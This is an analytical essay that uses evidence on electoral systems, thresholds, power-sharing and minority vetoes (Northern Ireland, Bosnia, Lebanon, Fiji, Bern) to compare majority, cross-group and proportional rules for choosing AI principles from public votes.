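After controlling for wealth, region, colonial history, ethnic diversity and other factors, moving from one seat per district to between four and six achieves an estimated three quarters of the possible reduction in disproportionality between votes and seats. It also achieves an estimated 80 per cent or more of the possible reduction in the ideological distance between voters and governments, although the data on distance cover only 22 countries. The drawbacks grow more slowly. Districts of this size produce about half the increase in the effective number of parties that the largest districts produce, and less than a third of the increase in the number of parties in government.

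Carey and Hix therefore recommend districts of roughly four to eight seats. The evidence is firmer for the gains than for the costs. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the number of seats per district had no measurable effect on the number of parties in government, perhaps because countries seldom change their electoral rules. They counted an election as a success if it did better than the median on disproportionality, ideological distance, number of parties and coalition size all at once. Even with the best number of seats per district, the predicted chance of success was only a little over 10 per cent.

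### Whether governments match their voters

A parliament can reflect voters' views even when the government it produces does not. Political scientists call the match between government and voters "congruence", and usually measure it by the distance on a left–right scale between the government and the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right.

Both plurality voting and PR can produce governments close to the median voter. Under plurality voting, two large parties compete for the centre before the election. Under PR, parties spread out, but the party in the middle is hard to leave out of a coalition, so negotiations after the election move the government back towards the centre. Early studies by G. Bingham Powell and colleagues found that PR brought governments close to the median more reliably. Later studies found that governments are about equally close under both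 systems; Bormann and Golder cite four, including Blais and Bodet (2006) and Golder and Stramski (2010).

Carey and Pocasangre report Powell's explanation for the change, which is that parties in countries with single-member districts happened to hold similar positions in the 1990s. On this account, plurality voting represents voters as well as PR does when polarization is low, but less well when it is high. They also note that Golder and Stramski, who compared the whole spread of opinion instead of only its middle, found that parliaments elected by PR were more representative than those elected by plurality.

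So the advantage of PR is clearer for parliaments than for governments. A list of statements is like the parliament in these studies, and the trained model's behaviour is like the government, so a proportional rule should give a list that better reflects the range of opinion among participants. But the studies give no reason to expect that the model's answers will also be closer to what the typical participant wants, because under PR governments return to the centre through coalition bargaining.

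### Lasting governments, clear blame and contented losers

Governments tend to last longer under plurality voting, because the largest party usually gets a bonus in seats and can govern alone. Carey and Pocasangre cite work by Taagepera and Sikk (2010) that explains this as a matter of degree. When each district and the whole assembly have fewer seats, the largest party tends to win a larger share of them and governments last longer. PR with few seats per district can therefore come close to the stability of plurality systems. Kaminski adds that coalitions break up sooner when they have more partners and when those partners stand further apart, and he cites Israel, the Netherlands and Bulgaria, where repeated inconclusive elections have produced untenable coalitions.

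Coalitions can also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame, because each governing party can blame the others. When a single party governs, voters who dislike the results know which party to vote against. In recent research, however, Carey and Pocasangre report that voters can assign responsibility about equally well under proportional representation if the parties form distinct camps and the districts have around four to ten seats.

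They also point out that knowing whom to blame is little help to a voter with no acceptable alternative. In Germany, Rudolph and Däubler (2016) found that voters were more likely to punish politicians involved in a scandal under open-list PR than in single-member districts. An open list lets people vote against a candidate without abandoning the party, which they can't do in a single-member district.

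Anderson and Guillory, in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997), used surveys from 11 European democracies and found that people who had voted for the losing side were less satisfied with democracy than winners in every country, but that the gap was narrower where institutions were more consensual. This is more relevant to public input than Lijphart's national averages because it measures the losers' satisfaction separately. But losers in consensual systems usually keep some influence over policy through parliament. A cross-group or proportional rule for choosing AI principles would instead give them protection from a statement they dislike or a place on the list, and would narrow the gap only if that were enough to satisfy them.

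### Polarization and the stakes of losing

Bormann and Golder connect these findings through what people stand to lose in an election. They draw on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argues that elections keep the peace if the losers have a fair chance of winning later and can bear being governed by their opponents until then. Plurality voting keeps the stakes low by drawing the main parties towards the centre, but if the parties polarize anyway, it raises the stakes sharply because the winner takes everything. PR lets a wider range of parties into parliament, and the need for a coalition limits what any of them can do. Bormann and Golder conclude that majoritarian systems are good at preventing polarization but bad at coping with it.

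Their data show that much depends on circumstances. In 199 elections since 2012, experts rated the integrity of PR elections slightly higher, but the two groups overlapped heavily on all 11 aspects they judged. In a separate dataset starting in 1945, the differences in harassment of the opposition, biased media and similar abuses were not statistically significant once Bormann and Golder allowed for national wealth or compared countries within the same region. Valentim and Dinas (2024), cited by Carey and Pocasangre, examined 320 elections in 38 countries and found that having many parties harmed democracy only when the election was highly polarized.

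If this carries over to AI principles, an organiser should look at how far the participants disagree before choosing a rule. The minority loses little under the majority's list when the groups want similar things. That list is risky if the groups are far apart, but a proportional list lacks the coalition talks that make proportional representation safer in a divided country.

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that countries do not adopt electoral systems at random. Kaminski warns that whatever led a country to choose PR may also explain its later politics. With votes on statements, a researcher can instead compare several rules by applying them to the same votes.

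### How many people can claim a place

The number of statements to be chosen corresponds to district magnitude. If an exercise has 1,000 participants and adopts 95 statements, the group size needed for a claim under justified representation, n/k, is 1,000/95, or about 10.5. Any 11 people who approve the same statement therefore have a claim.

| Places to fill | People needed for a claim, out of 1,000 | Vote share above which d'Hondt guarantees a seat |
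|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 16.7% |
| 19 | 53 | 5% |
| 95 | 11 | 1.04% |

In a parliament, a threshold this low would admit many tiny parties. The effect on a list is milder, because participants approve many statements while most voters choose one party. Under proportional approval voting, a tiny group gets its own statement only if its members reject almost everything that everyone else wants. Suppose 94 places are filled and two statements compete for the last. One has 600 supporters who each approve 60 statements already on the list, so it would add 600/61, or about 9.8, to the score. The other has 11 supporters who approve nothing on the list, so it would add 11 and win. If those 11 people each approved just one statement already on the list, their statement would add only 5.5 and lose.

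The 11 could also raise the value of their own statement from 5.5 to 11 by pretending not to like the one popular statement they support, which the others will carry anyway. Proportional approval voting can thus reward people for deserting popular statements, the reverse of Duverger's psychological effect, in which plurality voting rewards them for deserting small parties. The risk of such strategic voting is slight in a single exercise whose participants don't know the rule, and greater if organisers publish the rule and repeat the exercise.

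Claims this small are also nearly impossible to verify. The average statement in Huang and colleagues' exercise received at most 139 votes. If 11 people in 1,000 support a statement, only one or two of its 139 voters would be supporters, and the organiser could not tell their votes from careless clicks.

Carey and Hix prefer small districts partly because voters struggle to compare many parties and to assign responsibility among coalition partners. Neither problem limits the length of a list, so their work does not imply that a list should have four to eight statements. A constitution also needs enough principles to cover its subject.

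Their finding does suggest that an organiser could divide a long list by subject, with perhaps 16 subjects and six places in each, much as a country can elect a large parliament from small districts. A group would then need 167 of the 1,000 participants to claim a place within a subject, instead of 11 to claim one on the undivided list. Unlike voters in districts, everyone could vote on every subject. But whoever defined the subjects would have some of the power of those who draw electoral districts, since a minority's favourite statement has a better chance in a subject with few popular rivals.

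### Legal thresholds

Countries that want PR without very small parties usually set a legal threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to win seats. About half of national parliamentary elections have one. Kaminski gives 5 per cent as the most common level, with 2 per cent in Denmark, 3.25 in Israel and 7 in Turkey, which lowered its threshold from 10 in 2022. Bochsler and colleagues calculate that a 5 per cent threshold is as demanding as a district with 19 seats.

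An electoral threshold can leave many voters without representation when small parties fail to unite. In Poland's 1993 election, most of the divided conservative parties fell short of the 5 per cent of votes required of parties or the 8 per cent required of coalitions. Two parties descended from those of the communist regime won 65.9 per cent of the seats with 35.8 per cent of the votes.

An organiser who used this remedy for statements would have to apply it to groups, because people approve so many statements that requiring 5 per cent approval for each would exclude very few. The organiser could guarantee a place only to groups of at least 50 in 1,000 participants and fill the remaining places by overall approval. Five groups of 40 people might then get no places, although together they make up a fifth of the participants. Unlike the Polish parties, which could have merged, people who have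 never met but wrote similar statements depend on the organisers to notice the similarity and combine the statements.

Several countries exempt recognised minorities from the electoral threshold, as Poland does for its German minority. An organiser who copied this would have to decide which minorities deserve an exemption, a decision that proportional rules otherwise avoid.

Passing a threshold also depends only on a group's size, so a hateful demand from 60 people would get in while a harmless one from 40 would not. Parliaments can tolerate this because the other members can outvote an extremist in later decisions. But once developers train a model on a statement, there is no later vote in each conversation to overrule it. A high threshold, or moderation before the vote, is therefore easier to justify for statements than for parties.

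### Which costs of PR reach a list of principles

The best-known drawback of proportional representation, unstable government, does not apply to a list of AI principles. A coalition cabinet falls when its partners quarrel and it loses its majority, but a list needs no majority to stay in force. A small group therefore can't threaten to bring the list down unless it gets more, as a small party can in a coalition.

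Fragmentation does carry over, because a proportional rule can produce a list of principles that contradict each other. In the earlier case of participants split 60 to 40 over whether a model should give political opinions, a proportional rule may adopt both opposing statements, since both groups are large. A rule that adopts only statements with majority approval cannot adopt both unless some participants approved both. With 95 statements, there are 4,465 pairs that might conflict, which is too many to assume that none do, though software could help check them.

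Requiring majority approval for each statement does not rule out every contradiction. Suppose participants vote on three statements: the model should answer every medical question, it should always explain the evidence in full, and it should keep its answers short. A model could follow any two of these, though following the last two would mean declining questions that need a long answer. It could not follow all three. If each third of the participants approves a different pair, every statement has two-thirds support, but no participant has approved all three.

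Someone then has to reconcile the conflicting statements, as coalition partners do after an election. The developer may do this by editing the statements or ranking them by priority, or the model may do it, as in Huang and colleagues' exercise. Bormann and Golder complain that coalition parties usually bargain in private, so voters cannot see how their votes affected the outcome. The objection is stronger here because coalition parties at least represent their voters, while the developer represents none of the groups. A model may also resolve conflicts without leaving a record that participants could inspect.

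Responsibility becomes unclear for the same reason. If a model gives a bad answer, the developer can blame the public's list, and participants can reply that they never approved the developer's interpretation of it. A majority list reduces this problem only to the extent that fewer of its principles conflict.

Parties sometimes announce their coalition before the election so that voters can see which government they are choosing. An organiser could similarly use the first round of votes to draft several complete lists of principles, each stating how the model should settle the main conflicts between principles, and let participants choose among the lists. Only one list would win, so the minority's protection would depend on what the drafters had put into every list.

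## Case studies: power-sharing and cross-group vote-seeking in divided societies

Two schools of political science give different advice to societies where people vote by ethnicity, religion or language and the same groups keep losing. One recommends that each group elect its own leaders, who then govern together. The other recommends elections that make politicians seek votes from several groups. An organiser deciding between a proportional list and a cross-group score faces a similar choice.

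### Two remedies for permanent minorities

Lijphart's consociational package of grand coalition, proportionality, autonomy and mutual vetoes accepts existing group divisions. It gives each group its own representatives and requires the leaders to settle their differences in government. Horowitz objects that leaders who need votes only from their own group compete mainly with rivals inside it, who can accuse them of conceding too much, so they lose votes by compromising. He would give politicians a reason to compromise by making them depend on voters from other groups. In *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, Reilly (2020) defends this approach and finds that voting across ethnic lines is more common than the approach's critics believe.

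Horowitz prefers the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates for a single seat. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out and those ballots pass to the next choice, until someone has a majority. This can produce vote pooling, in which leaders seek support outside their group and voters exchange votes across group lines. In a hypothetical example, two districts have 100 voters each. In both, group A has two candidates, one of them a moderate, and group B has one. Group A's voters all rank their group's other candidate second, and group B's voters all rank A's moderate second.

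| First choices | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's hardliner | 38 | 38 |
| A's moderate | 32 | 28 |
| B's candidate | 30 | 34 |

In District 1, B's candidate drops out and the moderate wins by 62 to 38. Under plurality voting the hardliner would have won, so the moderate has good reason to court B's voters. In District 2, which has only four more B voters, the moderate drops out first and the hardliner wins by 66 to 34. In both districts the moderate would beat either rival head to head. The alternative vote rewards moderates only if they have enough first choices to avoid early elimination.

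Cross-group scores avoid this problem because they do not eliminate anything in rounds. If all voters approve their top two candidates, the moderate has full support in both groups in both districts, and so has the highest product and the highest minimum.

The alternative vote also needs districts in which the groups are mixed, and these are hard to draw where groups live apart. The single transferable vote, a proportional system with ranked ballots, uses larger districts with several seats, which makes mixing easier. But candidates then need a smaller share of the vote to win, which, as Bogaards points out, gives them less incentive to seek votes from other groups.

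Swiss elections cast doubt on whether minorities need proportional representation (PR). Stojanovic (2006), in *Do Multicultural Democracies Really Require PR?*, compared the size of each Swiss language group with its share of seats in parliament. French speakers made up 20.5 per cent of Swiss citizens and held 21.7 per cent of the seats in the upper house between 1979 and 2007, although all but one of the cantons elect its members by majoritarian rules. In the lower house, each language group already held a roughly proportional share of seats in 1911, before Switzerland adopted PR, and still does. The districts follow cantonal borders, and most cantons have a single official language. PR did change the balance between parties, but Swiss parties do not divide along language lines.

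The Swiss case suggests that proportional lists may miss the divisions that matter most to a minority, because a proportional rule allocates shares according to the divisions that appear in the votes.

### Votes across the divide in Fiji and Papua New Guinea

Fiji held three elections under the alternative vote, in 1999, 2001 and 2006. Its main groups are ethnic Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. The 1997 constitution combined the alternative vote with a consociational rule requiring the prime minister to offer cabinet posts to every party with at least a tenth of the seats.

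In Fiji's 1999 election, votes crossed the ethnic divide but did not help moderates. Two moderate parties, one from each ethnic group, had negotiated the constitution and were in government. Opposition parties from both groups joined forces to remove them. The Fijian Labour Party, which dominated the Indo-Fijian vote, won an absolute majority of seats with the help of lower preferences from ethnic Fijians who opposed the government. A coup overthrew the new Labour-led government the following year.

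Fraenkel and Grofman, whose work Bogaards reviews, concluded that the alternative vote had helped extremists and punished moderates in both the 1999 and 2001 elections in Fiji. Horowitz blamed flaws in the design. Fiji had reserved 46 of its 71 seats for contests among voters of a single ethnic category, so candidates could not pool votes across groups in almost two thirds of the seats.

By 2006 one party dominated among ethnic Fijians and another among Indo-Fijians. The ethnic Fijian party won a majority but formed a coalition with its Indo-Fijian opponent, and together they had the support of about four fifths of the voters in each group. The army overthrew this government after eight months. With so few elections and so many coups, Fiji is weak evidence of how either institution would work in a country whose army accepted the results.

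The 1999 result suggests a risk in cross-group scores, since people in different groups can support the same thing for opposite reasons. If one group finds an AI model too cautious and another finds it too permissive, both may approve the statement "the developer should change how the model handles sensitive topics". The statement would score well even though the groups want opposite changes.

Papua New Guinea is the more encouraging case for vote pooling. Before independence, it used the alternative vote in the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Most districts contained many small clans, none large enough to win alone, so candidates had to ask other clans for second preferences. After independence the country changed to plurality voting. By the 1990s many members of parliament were winning with less than a fifth of the vote, and a candidate could win by mobilising a single clan. Reilly argued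 in 1997 that the earlier system had encouraged more cooperative campaigns. In 2007 the country returned to ranked ballots, with three preferences per voter.

The comparison is imperfect because independence also raised the value of winning a seat. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because when there are dozens of small groups, no candidate can win without support from other groups. Fiji had two large groups, so an exercise in which software finds two big opinion groups resembles Fiji more closely.

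### Mixed systems in Lebanon and Malaysia

Lebanon reserves its 128 parliamentary seats for particular religious communities, half of them for Christians and half for Muslims. These quotas are consociational, but until 2018 every voter in a district voted for all of its seats, whatever the voter's own religion. Maronite Christian candidates competed only with other Maronites, and they could win by attracting Muslim votes. Horowitz admired how strongly this encouraged cooperation between groups.

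The effect depended on the district boundaries. Where Muslims were the majority in a district with two Maronite seats, they could in practice choose the Maronite members. Many Lebanese Christians complained that these members represented them in name only. Bogaards calls this uni-directional vote pooling, because one group chooses the other's representatives without needing the other's votes to elect its own. Croats have made the same complaint about the election of their member of Bosnia's presidency.

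The same thing could happen to an organiser who reserves places on a list for statements about a minority's concerns but lets everyone vote on which statements fill them. The majority would then choose the versions it finds easiest to accept. A proportional rule avoids this because a group's members secure a place with their own approvals.

In Lebanon, PR became a threat to power-sharing when the two main Shia parties, Hezbollah and Amal, wanted to combine it with an end to the religious quotas. These quotas give the growing Shia population fewer seats than its numbers would justify. Sunni and Christian parties objected that the proposal would undermine the inclusion of all communities. The country adopted PR in 2017 but kept the quotas, and Bogaards finds that the first election under the new law did little to change the balance between religions.

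Malaysian parties pooled votes across ethnic groups without any special electoral rule. Before independence, Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed an alliance to contest plurality elections in single-member districts. It and its successor, the Barisan Nasional, governed until 2018. The parties shared power within the alliance, so their power-sharing depended on the vote pooling that kept the alliance in office. The opposition at first appealed to ethnic resentments, then began forming its own cross-ethnic alliances in the 1990s. Bogaards adds that growing authoritarianism and favouritism towards Malays made the arrangement less fair. Long periods of cross-group government can therefore leave one group in charge.

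### Whether the two approaches help each other

Bogaards also asks how the two approaches affect each other in countries that mix them. Consociational institutions are designed for inclusion and centripetal ones for moderation, and a government can have both.

Power-sharing and cross-group vote-seeking appear to be compatible in Burundi. The constitution requires the National Assembly to be 60 per cent Hutu and 40 per cent Tutsi, and the law requires each party to put forward a mixed list of candidates. If the elected members do not meet these quotas, extra members join without changing the balance between parties. Tutsi politicians therefore enter parliament through parties that also need Hutu votes. Violence and authoritarian rule returned after the president sought an unconstitutional third term, though by then the main conflict was political rather than ethnic.

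In Fiji, power-sharing and cross-group vote-seeking may have worked against each other. Horowitz argued that the promise of cabinet seats let small parties campaign on exclusive ethnic demands and still enter government, which gave them less reason to form alliances before the election. Bogaards considers this plausible but hard to establish, since conditions for vote pooling were already poor.

Northern Ireland combines the single transferable vote with a power-sharing government, in which the d'Hondt method entitles parties to ministries according to their seats. Some scholars credit this guarantee with moderating the hardline parties, which had a share of power to protect. Others think it gives voters a reason to prefer a "tribune" party, the strongest available advocate for their community, because the real bargaining happens after the election. Both could be true, since hardline parties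 may soften their positions while voters abandon the moderate parties. Bogaards found no study that separates the effects of the electoral system from those of the guaranteed ministries.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland also has one of the best-documented minority vetoes. The 1998 Belfast Agreement, which largely ended three decades of violence, created an Assembly whose members register as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Any 30 members can require cross-community support for a measure by signing a petition of concern. The measure then needs either a majority of all members voting, of unionists voting and of nationalists voting, or 60 per cent of all members voting and 40 per cent of those voting in each bloc.

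A vote in January 2026 illustrates the rule. The motion supported a request for Northern Ireland's representatives to have observer status in the European Parliament. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record the result:

| Bloc | Members voting | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | 34 | 34 | 100% |
| Unionist | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 16 | 16 | 100% |
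| All | 83 | 50 | 60.2% |

The motion failed. If the three blocs were opinion groups and the motion a statement, its minimum-group approval would be 0 and its Polis score about 0.03, although a simple count of approvals would put it well above half. Later that day the Assembly voted on a motion for a European Union office in Belfast, and again every unionist who voted opposed it. That motion passed by 47 votes to 29 because nobody had petitioned against it. A cross-group score would have rejected both motions, whereas the petition blocks only motions that a group chooses to challenge.

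Parties in the Northern Ireland Assembly often used petitions of concern. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, count 159 since 1998, on subjects that include the Irish language, flags, abortion and planning reform. Most came between 2011 and 2016. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* examined every petition from that period and found that the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then the only party with the 30 members needed to table one alone, had tabled 82 on its own. In November 2015 the DUP used one to block same-sex marriage, which the Assembly had supported by 53 votes to 52. Between 2012 and 2016, petitions also blocked any penalty for three of the five members found guilty of misconduct.

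The 115 petitions overstate the number of disputes, because they concerned only 31 bills and motions, and many targeted separate amendments to the same welfare bill. The Assembly also kept legislating despite the veto. The legal scholar Alex Schwartz found that it passed 86 laws between 2007 and 2014, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. He told The Detail that the number of petitions was less of a problem than their use, since members often petitioned over ordinary policy disagreements. Neither the petition count nor the law count includes proposals that nobody put forward because a petition was certain.

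In January 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort. The Northern Ireland Office's *The First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2020) lists the agreed changes. A petition would need signatures from at least two parties and a written statement of reasons, and 14 days would pass before the vote. Members would no longer be able to use petitions against bills at their second stage (the debate on general principles), penalties for misconduct, or motions without legal effect.

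Two years later nobody had tabled another petition, and the UK Government's *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022) concluded that no further reform was needed. But changes in seat numbers may explain the lull just as well as restraint does. In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90, and the DUP fell to 28 seats, too few to petition alone. The 30 signatures required also became a larger share of the membership, rising from 28 to 33 per cent.

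Petitions returned once the unionist parties acted together. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, the January 2026 veto of that motion was the first successful one since the same-sex marriage vote. The motion had no legal effect, so the 2020 agreement should have protected it. The British parliament had passed the necessary law in 2022, but the Assembly had still not introduced the relevant standing orders. The 14-day delay did apply. Members presented the petition on 8 December 2025 and 32 of them confirmed it on 22 December, apparently without anyone changing sides in between.

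In June 2026 unionists petitioned against raising the age of criminal responsibility. Ni4kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility* reports that the DUP had the support of a smaller unionist party and four members of a third. The nationalist SDLP's *O’Toole* (2026) called the episode a farce and said that most of the Assembly favoured the change. Schwartz's complaint about the earlier petitions seems to apply here too, since it is hard to see the age at which a child can be prosecuted as a vital interest of one community.

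In November a petition defeated a bill to make the education department plan for Irish-medium schooling. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present voted for the bill. Language is the sort of vital interest that the petition exists to protect, but any veto can only block laws. Nationalists could use it to stop a law that would harm their language, but not to pass this one, and unionists could use it to block the bill.

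The same episodes also show an advantage of giving both sides the same veto, since the rule did not have to be rewritten when a different side needed protection. Unionists were the larger bloc when the Assembly began, but they were 40 per cent of those taking part in the January 2026 vote. Emerson (2026), in *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority*, connects their use of the petition to that change.

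### A veto on the whole system

Northern Ireland's long breakdowns came from a different power. The first minister and deputy first minister, one from each side, hold a joint office, and the government cannot function if either resigns and their party refuses to nominate a replacement. Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, resigned in January 2017, and the institutions did not return until January 2020. The DUP's first minister resigned in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trading arrangements, and civil servants largely ran Northern Ireland until that breakdown ended in early 2024. An earlier suspension ran from 2002 to 2007.

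Levy and O'Flynn treat the petition as a prominent factor in these crises, among many others. But restricting petitions would not have prevented the two most recent breakdowns, since a single party caused each by leaving office. The parties and governments were still arguing over a single party's power to do this in late 2026. In September the Irish prime minister planned to ask his British counterpart to consider removing it (The Irish Times, *Martin to raise North parties’ blocking veto at Burnham meeting*, 2026). In October the DUP threatened to block Sinn Féin's business but stopped short of bringing down the government (Love Ballymena, *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont*, 2026). The SDLP then proposed passing the nomination to the next eligible party if one refuses (4NI, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026).

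Participants in a public-input exercise cannot stop the process the way some parties can bring down a power-sharing government. Only the developer can do that, by declining to use the list of principles. Unlike a governing party, which needs its partners to govern, the developer can operate its model without the participants.

### Bosnia and the search for an umpire

The constitution that ended Bosnia and Herzegovina's war in 1995 includes a veto explicitly for vital interests. The upper house of parliament has five delegates each from the Bosniac, Croat and Serb peoples. A majority of any group's delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. The proposal then needs a majority of each group's delegates to pass. If another group's delegates object to the declaration, a commission of three, one from each group, has five days to settle the matter before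 it goes to the Constitutional Court.

The constitution does not define a vital interest, so the group that invokes one is the first to judge whether its claim is valid. A law also needs a minimum level of support from the representatives of each of the country's two regions, which gives politicians another way to block decisions. They have used this regional veto more often, and they do not have to claim a vital interest to use it.

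When Bosnian politicians cannot agree, the High Representative, an internationally appointed official, can decide for them. This official has the final say on how to interpret the civilian part of the peace agreement and can issue binding decisions, which since 1997 have included imposing laws and dismissing elected officials. This power can end a deadlock, but it also allows local leaders to refuse unpopular compromises and leave the High Representative to take the blame. Levy and O'Flynn note serious questions about whom the office answers to. Its authority also depends on local acceptance. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of the Serb-majority region, of defying the High Representative's decisions.

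On paper, Northern Ireland's veto was milder, because a special committee was supposed to check whether a measure that drew a petition of concern met equality requirements. According to a briefing by the human rights organisation CAJ (2018), the Assembly had never referred a petition to the committee by January 2018. Politicians could ignore the committee, so it did not restrain them.

Levy and O'Flynn propose a permanent body that would review each veto and uphold or reject it, giving reasons. Over time, parties would learn from its decisions which claims are likely to succeed, and might stop making weak ones. Levy and O'Flynn prefer a commission or a small panel of citizens to a court, partly because political fights over vetoes could damage the courts' other work.

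Levy and O'Flynn draw on theories of deliberation for three standards that such a body should apply. First, each group should offer reasons that others could accept, and not, for example, reasons that depend on its own religion. Second, where possible, the umpire should look for a solution that serves the interests behind each side's position. Levy and O'Flynn cite the 1978 negotiations between Egypt and Israel, which both wanted control of the Sinai Peninsula. Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so Egypt regained the land and much of it became a demilitarised zone. Third, where no such solution exists, the groups should divide the losses fairly.

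Levy and O'Flynn apply these ideals through the proportionality test that courts in many countries use for conflicts over rights. A court typically asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it advances that aim, whether a less harmful measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. The third question is especially useful for assessing a veto, because it means considering whether amending the proposal would protect the group just as well as blocking it would.

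Limiting group vetoes to a fixed list of subjects would prevent some abuse, but a community's vital interests change over time. A supermajority requirement would avoid naming groups, but it can also produce deadlock. Lebanon's parliament elects a president by a two-thirds majority, and by convention the president is a Maronite Christian. One candidate, Suleiman Frangieh, had the backing of the Shia party Hezbollah but not of the largest Christian party. The presidency was vacant for more than two years before parliament chose someone else in January 2025.

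An organiser of public input could adopt Levy and O'Flynn's proposal more easily than a country could. A small panel drawn from all the opinion groups could hear objections to each draft statement, ask what interest the objectors want to protect, and propose new wording. But this would move some power from the participants to the panel, whose members might misjudge the interests of an unfamiliar minority.

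### Evidence from many countries

The effects of institutions cannot be separated from those of wars, armies and individual leaders in a single case, so several studies have compared large numbers of countries. Their results differ, largely because they measure different things.

Selway and Templeman (2012), in *The Myth of Consociationalism?*, compared about a hundred countries to test whether power-sharing institutions reduce political violence more in ethnically diverse societies, as Lijphart's theory implies. They found little support for this. In the most diverse countries, proportional representation and parliamentary government were associated with more violence.

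In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied how long democracies survived between 1975 and 2015. They distinguished three kinds of institutions: inclusive ones, such as reserved seats for ethnic groups; dispersive ones, such as federalism; and constraining ones, such as independent courts and protected rights. Inclusive institutions helped democracies survive only after civil conflict, and dispersive ones made post-conflict democracies less stable. Constraining institutions helped whether or not there had been a recent conflict.

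This last finding does not favour any of the three kinds of selection rule, because courts and rights limit what a government may do whoever wins. For AI principles, the counterpart would be a set of protections that no vote on statements could remove. An organiser could combine these protections with majority, cross-group or proportional selection.

Research by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues is more favourable to power-sharing. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Cederman, Wimmer and Min recorded which ethnic groups held power in each country, whatever the constitution required. Groups without access to power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it. Cederman's later work with Bormann and others, *Power Sharing* (2019), found that formal rules requiring power-sharing reduced the risk of conflict mostly by leading politicians to share power in practice.

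All these comparisons have a selection problem. Countries often adopt power-sharing because they have just had a war or fear one, which makes the institutions look worse than they are. Governments may also share power mainly with groups that already cooperate, which makes inclusion look better than it is. To avoid this problem, Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, used differences between British and French colonial rule that affected which groups held power at independence. They still found that including a group made conflict less likely. This is some of the best evidence that inclusion itself matters, although the study covers only former colonies, and conflict is a more extreme outcome than any that organisers of public input need to worry about.

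Adopting a group's statement does not give its members a say in later decisions about the model. A proportional list of principles is therefore closer to a formal guarantee of seats than to the actual access to power that Cederman and colleagues measured.

### What to expect from lists of principles

By analogy, cross-group scores should favour moderate statements and drop some that a group cares about most. A proposal like the Irish-language bill would fail, because it mattered a great deal to one side and the other side rejected it. Approval votes do not record how much a statement matters to someone, so the score would not show the loss. An organiser could test the prediction by asking participants to mark the one statement they most want on the list, then counting how many of each opinion group's marked statements each rule leaves out.

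Vetoes are meant to protect groups from outcomes they fear, but groups will probably also use them in ordinary disagreements. If a group gives up nothing by blocking a statement, it has no reason to save its veto for a vital interest. The proportional veto core limits this by tying a coalition's blocking power to its size. Northern Ireland's signature threshold limited only who could use the veto, so a party with enough members could use it as often as it liked. Anonymous participants, unlike parties, cannot win support by being seen to defend their community, so overuse may be milder than in Northern Ireland unless campaign groups organise the votes.

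Proportional lists would probably preserve the divisions among participants, because each group can win places without appealing to anyone else. If participants also know that the developer will later reconcile conflicting statements, they have a reason to support the most forceful version of their view, as voters do when they choose a tribune party before coalition talks. This is the least certain of the three predictions, because Northern Ireland's communities existed long before its electoral rules, whereas most people in an opinion group do not know the group exists. The risk would grow if an organiser published the groups, named them and invited the same participants back for another round.

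## A Swiss rule that multiplies votes, and who counts as a group

If everyone votes on who or what fills a place reserved for a minority, the majority can decide, as in Lebanon. If only the minority votes, it may choose something that everyone else rejects. The Swiss canton of Bern solves this problem for a seat in its government by multiplying two vote counts, much as Polis multiplies agreement rates.

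### The seat for the Bernese Jura

The canton of Bern has about a million inhabitants, most of whom speak German. Only 5 per cent live in the Bernese Jura, where 86 per cent of people speak French. Three neighbouring districts left Bern in the late 1970s to form a new canton. Bern's constitution guarantees one of the seven government seats to a French speaker who lives in the Bernese Jura.

*Squaring the Circle* (Mueller, Bühlmann and Zuber, 2018) traces the present rule to the 1986 election. At that time, the seat went to whoever won the most votes across the whole canton. Aubry won almost twice as many votes in the region as her rival Hofstetter, but Hofstetter had more votes overall and took the seat. French-speaking politicians concluded that the German-speaking majority had chosen the region's representative for it.

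Two mathematicians proposed a remedy the following year. A parliamentary committee first rejected it as too complicated, then accepted it after protests from the region. In 1993, 78 per cent of voters approved the new constitution that contained it. The seat now goes to the eligible candidate with the highest score:

score = √(votes in the Bernese Jura × votes in the whole canton)

This is the geometric mean of the two counts. To win in the first round, a candidate must also pass a minimum number of votes in the whole canton, which was 73,014 in 2014. If the candidate with the highest score is not among the top seven overall, that candidate replaces the person in seventh place.

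### What the rule has decided

| Election | Candidate | Votes in the Bernese Jura | Votes in the whole canton | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, second round (before the rule) | Hofstetter (elected) | 3,813 | 69,054 | 16,227 |
| | Aubry | 7,339 | 60,391 | 21,053 |
| 2006 | Perrenoud (elected) | 3,672 | 79,251 | 17,059 |
| | Zuber | 4,900 | 5,980 | 5,413 |
| 2014 | Perrenoud (elected) | 5,889 | 86,468 | 22,566 |
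| | Bühler | 4,919 | 94,957 | 21,612 |
| 2026 | Schnegg (elected) | 5,363 | 108,022 | 24,069 |
| | Gullotti | 4,189 | 87,956 | 19,195 |

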